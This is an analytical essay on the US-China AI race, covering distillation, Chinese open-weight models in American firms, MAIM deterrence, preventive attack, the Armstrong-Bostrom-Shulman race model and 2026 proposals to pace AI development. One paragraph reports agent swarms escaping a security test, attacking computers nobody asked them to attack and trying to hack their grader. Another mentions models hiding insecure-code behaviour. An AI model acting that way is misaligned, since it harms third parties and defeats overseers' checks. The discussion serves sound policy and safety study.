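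Ahmed and 虎嗅网 both name the American crackdown on distillation as one reason China has lost ground. If they are right, distillation had been helping China a good deal. But over the same months American developers were also speeding up and China was short of chips, so nobody can yet tell how much the crackdown contributed.

### Chinese models in American companies

Abilities also spread from China to the United States. On 20 November 2026 two House committees published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out much of the evidence. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool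 Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer noticed it. DoorDash told the committees that it had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. DoorDash counted any use that cost at least $5,000 in computing, so all 25 families together might have cost as little as $125,000. The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading library of open models, but downloads don't show who used a model or whether anyone did. The Airbnb figures are better evidence, because they describe a large company relying on a Chinese model every day.

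The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They consulted American frontier developers, whose models compete with the Chinese ones. Concern about Chinese AI extends to both parties, and the Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek had bipartisan support, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025).

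In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold cheaply to small American carriers. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can alter them, rename them and build them into other products. They also accuse Beijing of using state money and low prices to make foreign companies dependent.

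The comparison is weaker than it seems because a carrier needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba or Beijing does. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. Chinese models may also be losing their price advantage. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per test task, five times as much as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol, although a company running a downloaded model on its own chips would have different costs.

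Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A buyer might never notice this in ordinary tests. Open weights also help criminals, whatever country the model comes from, because a user can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model.

Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and an American programme to build open-weight models. A bill to promote American open models was already advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open models would reduce the country's dependence on China but make it harder to keep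 American abilities at home. To displace Qwen and Kimi, an American open model would have to be at least as good, and Chinese laboratories could download it on the day of its release. The United States could limit how much it gives away by releasing models only slightly better than the Chinese ones.

### Data that a rival can't download

Training data may be easier for a country to keep to itself. In August 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that American developers had largely exhausted the open internet as a source of text. It also found that China was systematically collecting data unavailable on websites from companies, their operations and the physical world, according to 信報財經新聞's *USCC:中國將數據視為戰略資產 AI競賽恐佔優*. Chinese companies have begun to list private datasets on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The Commission's November report has a chapter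 on the subject, subtitled "How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition".

The Commission expects the advantage to be greatest in robotics. Robots have to learn how objects slip, bend and break, and there is no collection of data on this comparable to the internet. China's factories and industrial robots can record this data in large quantities, which could help Chinese developers make software for both commercial and military robots. In an earlier paper, which The News covered, the Commission described a loop in which Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI and generate new data by using it, and developers then train better models on that data.

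Michael Kuiken, the Commission's vice-chair, said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy for the United States. The Chinese news site Guancha was scornful, and quoted the analyst Denis Simon as saying that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. That is a fair warning about the Commission's emphasis, but the claim about factories is still plausible. Having factories does not guarantee usable data, though, because companies record different things in different formats and have good reasons not to share their data with competitors. The Star's *Chinese robot makers' lament* (2026) reported that China's robot makers wish they had more data.

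The advantage also matters less in the race for superintelligence than in manufacturing. The skills that speed up AI research are mainly programming, mathematics and experimental design. In programming and mathematics, developers can have a model write its own practice problems and a computer check the answers. Records of how researchers and AI agents work together are also valuable, and the leading American laboratories probably have the best ones. American companies also sell data to China, and the House chairmen cite a Forbes report that data-labelling firms in the United States earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.

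### What governments have tried

The US government has changed its policy on controlling access to AI models more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration scrapped it before companies had to comply. In 2026 the Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, the official behind the Pax Silica alliance, said the restriction was meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks...* (2026).

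Restricting foreign access to a model makes distillation harder, but it also cuts off paying customers in allied countries, who may turn to Chinese models. It can't stop a Chinese company from buying answers through an American intermediary. Short restrictions make more sense as a way to give defenders time to fix their software before a model with strong hacking abilities becomes widely available.

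*US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing its own limits on model weights, training data and chip designs. China already requires a security review before companies send "important data" abroad, so tighter rules on training data would be a small step, but limits on weights would be a much larger change. They would protect whatever Chinese laboratories do better than American ones, but China would lose the foreign users it has won through open release. The State Council has also called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Limits wouldn't recover models that foreigners have already downloaded. A ban on publishing weights would also be one of the signs, described earlier, that China is racing.

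### What is a lead worth?

The value of a lead depends on what its owner can finish before the follower catches up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The House chairmen write that by September an American developer had judged a new open-weight model from Zhipu comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. That gave the defenders about five months, which is enough time to fix many programs but far too little for a state to build the sensors, drones and interceptors it would need to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

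A laboratory can extend its lead by using a model privately before selling it. Suppose a follower needs four months to match a model after its release. A leader that sells the model at once stays four months ahead, while one that waits three months stays seven months ahead. The length of task that models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, so waiting would let the leader's models manage tasks 3.8 times as long as the follower's, rather than 2.2 times. A follower that relied on distillation alone could never overtake the leader, because it would always have to wait for the next release.

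The leader could gain much more if the model sped up its AI research during those private months. But it would earn nothing from its best model while it waited, and it needs that income to pay for chips. A company with strong competitors can't afford to wait long, but a government could pay it to.

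## Would a rival let the other side finish first?

A government that paid a laboratory to keep its best model private would alarm its rival, which could see the data centres growing but not what ran inside them. A state that expects to lose its independence could try to stop the leader by force. The case for racing usually leaves out this possibility and assumes that the rival will either catch up or lose.

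### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the premises of people who favour racing to argue against it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, China has good reason to want superintelligence before the United States gets it. It also has good reason to see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and to consider attacking it.

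China would have to attack before the project succeeded, because a decisive American advantage would, by definition, leave it unable to deter anybody. It could use hackers or conventional missiles, rather than nuclear weapons, against data centres and chip factories and hope that the fighting stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman think this option makes an attack more likely, because leaders may expect to survive it.

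They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might try to hide its progress, but a project of that size would be visible from its construction sites, power use and chip orders. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't help either, because stopping China from stealing the American work and erasing the lead would give it more reason to use force.

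Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. Players in a game have nothing real at stake, so this is weak evidence about how real leaders would act. The logical argument is stronger. An advocate of racing who says superintelligence would decide which country survives can't also expect China to do nothing. The advocate can still reply that the risk of war is smaller than the risk of letting China finish first, and the trap argument doesn't rule that out.

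Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold back, and illustrate this with a simple game. Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, because of the dangers of war and of losing control, and the one left behind gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back scores an average of 10p and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, so a treaty with quite poor inspections would be enough.

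The result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. If being left behind means losing one's independence, a payoff of 0 looks too mild. If it is −100 instead, a country should hold back only if it is at least 93% sure that the other will. If racing also has a payoff of −50 whatever the other side does, the threshold falls to about 45%. A government that would rather finish alone than see both sides hold back will race even if it fully trusts its rival. According to RAND, whose game-theory study weighs the benefits of moving first against the risks, the two countries could end up in such a prisoner's dilemma.

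### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same danger but think governments could turn it into a form of deterrence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each superpower would make clear that it would sabotage any attempt by the other to gain dominance through AI, so neither would think the attempt worth making.

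A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, first spying on its rival's project, then covertly spoiling training runs, then attacking the computers more openly, and finally damaging the data centres. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also lists strikes on the centres' energy supply as a possibility. Each step would be a warning that worse was coming and would give the rival a chance to stop its project.

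For this to work, each side has to see roughly what the other is building, keep the means to disrupt it, and leave its own projects exposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on the steps in advance, open data centres to some inspection, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. A government that wanted to protect its project might build it near a city instead. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable.

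Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a standoff between rival states would be stable because their AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow research down. They expect a state with a vulnerable project to accept limits on both sides' projects rather than risk losing its own. They hope the standoff will last for some years, until inspections and agreements can replace it.

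They concede that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison is less reassuring than they intend. The campaign against Iran has included years of sabotage and, in 2025, air strikes, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

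### Could anyone enforce it?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, test MAIM against the conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. One is a clear red line. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and China would have to decide which step was worth fighting over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at fully autonomous research, in which huge numbers of AIs design the next generation without people. They add that a vague line can still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe an attack would provoke that response.

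Few states have much to gain from shutting down the American power grid in peacetime, whereas AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their research, and they do it gradually. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen steeply this year, but it is hard to say what percentage should count as a bid for dominance. The Chinese government has these figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

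David Abecassis raised the problem of timing in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that most projections say this would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold for responding if necessary. The evidence so far supports them, since METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, far short of an intelligence explosion.

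A red line can't deter a state if its rival can't see when it has been crossed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellite photographs can reveal roughly how many chips a data centre holds, but not whether those chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. A spy inside the laboratory could find out, so MAIM depends partly on poor security. If a laboratory met the SL5 standard, its rival would not know how the chips were being used.

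Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the fear of sabotage deters a state regardless of who might carry it out. An anonymous attack can do just as much damage, but it is a poor warning, since the victim may not know what it has to stop doing, or even that it was attacked. It might also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project, Washington could easily suspect China.

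A rival must also be able to hit the project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller, that neither country can strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could answer that saboteurs need to reach only the leading project. That would cause some delay, but perhaps not much. The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's November ranking together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, less than an eighth of the country's estimated 42 million. Losing all five could set the leading laboratories back by months, but the government could start again by pooling the remaining chips. China is more exposed because it has far less compute to fall back on.

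China would also have to believe that sabotage was worth the risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders considered American domination exactly as bad as nuclear war, an attack would make sense only if it reduced the chance of domination by more than it raised the chance of nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at one in six, an attack that halved it would justify an added risk of nuclear war of up to about 8%. An attack that only delayed the American project by six months would justify much less.

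Deterrence also requires restraint, because a state has little reason to obey a threat if it will suffer just as much for obeying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that halting a project sets the leader back about as much as losing it to sabotage, so the leader might as well carry on. Abecassis likewise doubted that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, and would face harsher measures later. This is a good answer where the later measures could lead to war, but it doesn't explain why the saboteur would stop. A paused project still has its chips, staff and model weights and could resume within days, so its rival would be tempted to keep sabotaging it. Inspectors could confirm that the pause was real, but then MAIM would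 become an arms-control treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

Rehman and his colleagues' most serious objection was that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side almost paranoid about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, whether or not anybody adopts their proposals. They are largely right, since China could attack an American data centre even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage would add to the danger, because leaders who had promised to act once a rival crossed a certain line would find it hard to wait for better evidence.

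Mazarr would rather have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they invest in intelligence, spare capacity and better defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Mazarr's plan suits the gradual, uneven progress he expects. But if one country began to pull away within months, the other would find its promise very hard to keep. The plan also conflicts with MAIM in practice, because a government can't both make its data centres harder to attack and keep them vulnerable to reassure its rival.

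### When do states attack first?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such attacks more or less tempting and applies them to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in all of them. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

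This finding reverses the usual worry that China would strike before the United States could finish. A state that is behind has only a forecast to act on, while one that already has AGI knows that it works and may expect its new capabilities to protect it from retaliation. If the finding is right, the danger would continue after one side had won the race, and the United States might be the attacker.

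The history of nuclear programmes offers some support for the low estimate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons or went to war in response. Leaders have been more cautious about larger targets. In 1963 President Kennedy's officials discussed using force to stop China from getting the bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the following month. Bombing can also fail to stop a programme, as when Iraq responded to the 1981 raid with a larger and more secret one.

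However, an attack on a nuclear power's homeland can stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman suppose. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck bases deep inside Russia and damaged nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and a strike on Memphis or Inner Mongolia in peacetime would be a far greater shock.

Mueller expects deterrence to work best against big, obvious attacks, whose consequences are plainly severe. A small act of sabotage seems less risky and is easier to deny, so threats do less to prevent it. Covert interference is therefore more likely than a missile strike, though it could still lead to one if the victim found out and retaliated.

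### Too little alarm, or too much

Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so won't go to war over it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power for doing something apparently harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

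RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about the size and date of the danger might make the pressure to act especially strong, or discourage leaders from taking great risks. Chinese leaders who waited for proof might wait until it was too late to act. More anxious leaders might see an American laboratory stop publishing, move staff to a guarded site and delay a release, and conclude that superintelligence was close, when the laboratory might only be protecting itself from theft. Analysts with too little information made this kind of mistake when they imagined a missile gap, and AI is harder to count than missiles.

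Rendall and colleagues add that each side might overestimate its own chances. Tests of AI are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same models and both think they were ahead. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) observes that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders about powerful AI may raise the risk of war, while keeping quiet leaves them unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he notes that companies seeking investment have an incentive to oversell it. The advice may also come too late, since *Qiushi* has already told Chinese officials that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival,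 and Trump keeps saying that whoever wins AI wins.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In an essay for a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, takes the uncommon view that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She argues that faster development would shorten this period, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

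Kreps expects that AGI, once it exists, will help governments avoid war. It could simulate how a blockade would affect an economy, or warn leaders when a rival would read a defensive move as an attack. Different countries could run their own systems but agree on common methods and formats, so that their forecasts started from similar assumptions. Even partial agreement about the likely results of an action would give diplomats a basis for negotiation.

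Kreps defends a fast race, but not an unrestrained or secret one. She assumes that governments can observe their rivals' test results and computing power. A race run on the survival argument would tend to remove that openness, because each side would hide its progress. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so her fast race might be slower than the one now under way. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners and governments have less time to handle crises.

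The Cold War comparison also supports Kreps less than it seems to. The crises over Korea, Berlin in 1961 and Cuba all came after both sides had the atomic bomb. Satellite photographs did more than faster missile production to correct the belief in a missile gap, which supports her case for openness but not her case for speed.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Katzke and Futerman imagine an attack meant to stop superintelligence, but data centres could also become targets in a war that began for other reasons. In Mueller's example of a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. The fear of starting a war protects these sites in peacetime, but that protection would be largely gone once a war had begun. China would then have less reason to spare an American data centre than a shipyard.

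Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a blockade would hold back American AI without an attack on American soil. Beijing might prefer that to striking Tennessee, but a blockade would work too slowly to stop a project that was months from finishing. It would make more sense years earlier, so Chinese leaders who believe the survival argument have a reason to act before they have much evidence.

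Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. The crisis would also make the race harder to interpret. If Washington were cut off from new chips, it might pool its existing ones in a few guarded sites to keep the armed forces and essential services supplied. Beijing could mistake this for the start of a national project to build superintelligence.

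## Does racing make loss of control more likely, and can a lead be spent on safety?

A country could win the race, avoid a war, and still be harmed because it couldn't control what it had built. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Developers try to prevent it by testing their models, studying how they reach their answers, and retraining those that misbehave. This work takes researchers, chips and time that a laboratory in a close race would rather use for its next model. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which companies cut back their precautions and governments loosen the rules.

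In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a security test, a small example of loss of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess by a competitor of OpenAI, though he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. The escape also doesn't prove that racing was to blame, since a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake, though it could also have spent longer on testing.

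Governments might also give up control deliberately. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, possibly including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances against this, but the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for retaliation, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. An AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy could trick it.

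### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be.

- Capability, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ.
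- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

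Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower stays behind, the follower scores s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its average score. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay in front therefore can't be any safer than that:

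s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower then scores 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to cut its safety further. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

The teams reach these levels through a series of small cuts. If both began with complete safety, the follower could take first place by dropping to just under 0.8. The leader could retake it by cutting its own safety slightly, and so on down to 0.4. If the leader could instead bind itself to complete safety and let the follower win, the chance of disaster would be about 20%, not 60%. The leader would lose nothing by its own scoring, because it would swap a 40% chance of a result worth 1 for an 80% chance of a result worth 0.5. But it would be tempted to break its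 promise as soon as the follower had settled on 0.8. The comparison also assumes that the follower would be as careful as the leader in the same position, which an American who distrusts Beijing would not accept.

When teams can see each other's abilities, having more competitors makes the race riskier. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives an average chance of disaster of 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the two front-runners are likely to be closer in ability. Knowing these abilities also adds to the danger. If neither of two teams knows its own ability or the other's, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to zero, because a team then gains no more from a small cut in safety than it loses. This is a problem for Kreps, who wants rival governments to see each other's test results, because a follower that learns it is close behind may start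 cutting corners. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about how safe a project is, differences in enmity between teams, and changes during the race. The model also omits theft, sabotage and treaties. It probably overstates the conflict between speed and safety, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions, and some safety work improves the product. But it assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, and nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence.

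### How much safety would a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, and concludes that the United States should race harder so that it has time to spare. A two-year lead would let it stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give much of its compute to safety research, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. Within its limits, the model supports this, since doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 removed two thirds of the danger.

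How much a real lead would help depends on how long precautions take. In the model, a lead of 1 equals the time a team could save by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay a project by two years, China's present lag of about seven months gives the United States a lead of 7/24, or about 0.29.

Opinions on the delay differ widely. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The table applies the formula to a seven-month lead.

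| Delay caused by full precautions | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0% | 42% |
| Two years | 42% | 71% |
| Five years | 77% | 88% |

If the safety work takes a year, the present American lead might be enough. If it takes five years, even Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would leave a 20% chance of disaster at the lower level of enmity and a 60% chance at the higher.

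The difference between the columns is the main weakness in his argument. A crash programme might double the American lead to 14 months. But if it also convinced Beijing that losing would be as bad as a disaster, and so raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster in the two-year row would still be 42%. The survival argument itself pushes enmity towards 1, because each side that accepts it believes it would lose its independence if defeated.

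Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, argue more broadly in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe and leave safety researchers less able to prevent it, while cooperation could bring most of the benefits at much less risk. An advocate of racing can reply that if China is determined to win anyway, enmity is already high and the lead is the only thing Washington can change. That reply is sound if China is so determined, but there is little public evidence of a Chinese crash programme.

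A lead also reduces the danger only if its holder uses it for safety. A government that fears for its survival will be tempted to extend a seven-month lead to ten months instead. For an American laboratory, the lead that matters most is over other American laboratories, which are its closest competitors. If Anthropic is only 0.05 ahead of OpenAI and enmity is 0.5, Anthropic's safety level is 0.1, however far behind DeepSeek is. Rules that bind every American developer, or a merged project, would let the leader use its whole lead over China for safety.

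### When does restraint pay?

RAND's 2025 study considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Suppose, for illustration, that each country scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that a country racing alone scores 5 while the other gets 0. Two countries that have agreed to hold back will both be tempted to cheat. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to race too, cheating scores 5(1 − d) + d on average, and holding back is at least as good once d reaches 50%. If racing alone brought world dominance and scored 21, inspectors would need a 90% chance of catching the cheat.

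The dilemma disappears if leaders think that racing alone would probably end in loss of control. A lone racer might then score only 2, less than the 3 it gets when both hold back, so each country would only need reassurance that the other was holding back too. Katzke and Futerman's scores have this form. An agreement is therefore easier to reach when leaders fear losing control to AI, and harder when they fear domination by the other country. It is difficult to negotiate a treaty with a president who dismisses the fear of losing control and repeats the fear of domination.

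### The 2026 debate on slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to a government that hadn't decided whether to slow down.

Amodei took up the idea in his September essay, which proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

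Amodei had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers could learn from if they had more time. This is a good answer to the charge that slowing down only postpones the danger. It also means that some safety research can't begin until a dangerous ability has started to appear.

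On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed at which AI improves AI. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe.

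Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. These estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest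 that waiting to use new models for research would gain far more time than starting one training run late.

If China did not slow down, a delay of two to five months would use up about a third to two thirds of a seven-month lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers who distil American models would have to wait longer for new ones. So the United States could probably delay once on its own and stay ahead, but not if it kept repeating such delays for several years.

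That is why proposals to slow down at home usually come with proposals to hold China back. In September Amodei wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, relays Amodei's answer to the objection that China won't wait, which is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

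Tighter controls would probably help to preserve the lead, at least for a few years, because they keep the compute gap wide. But Washington would also be asking Beijing to cooperate while doing what Beijing most resents, and the *Qiushi* essay already blames American controls for a loss of trust. The Cold War missile talks suggest that combining controls with cooperation isn't hopeless.

Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would be more convincing than a speech because it would require a sacrifice. But it would also shorten the lead his fallback depends on, so a government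 that expected the talks to fail would be reluctant to pause.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already raised a similar suspicion about the September essay, though unlike Sacks he favours regulation. He agrees that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that the man who wants to set the pace runs the company that is winning.

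This is partly right. Rules that slow everybody down tend to preserve the existing order, and a rich company can pay for audits more easily than a poor one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the company to suffer. Its leaked October draft would also have overridden some state laws.

But a company that wanted protection would have asked for a different law in November. The waiting period applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would often delay the leading company first. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. On balance, the charge of regulatory capture fits the October draft better than the November plan. Karpf's worry about self-regulation is a reason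 for Congress to write the rules and a public agency to enforce them, which is broadly what Amodei now proposes.

### What the talks with China produced

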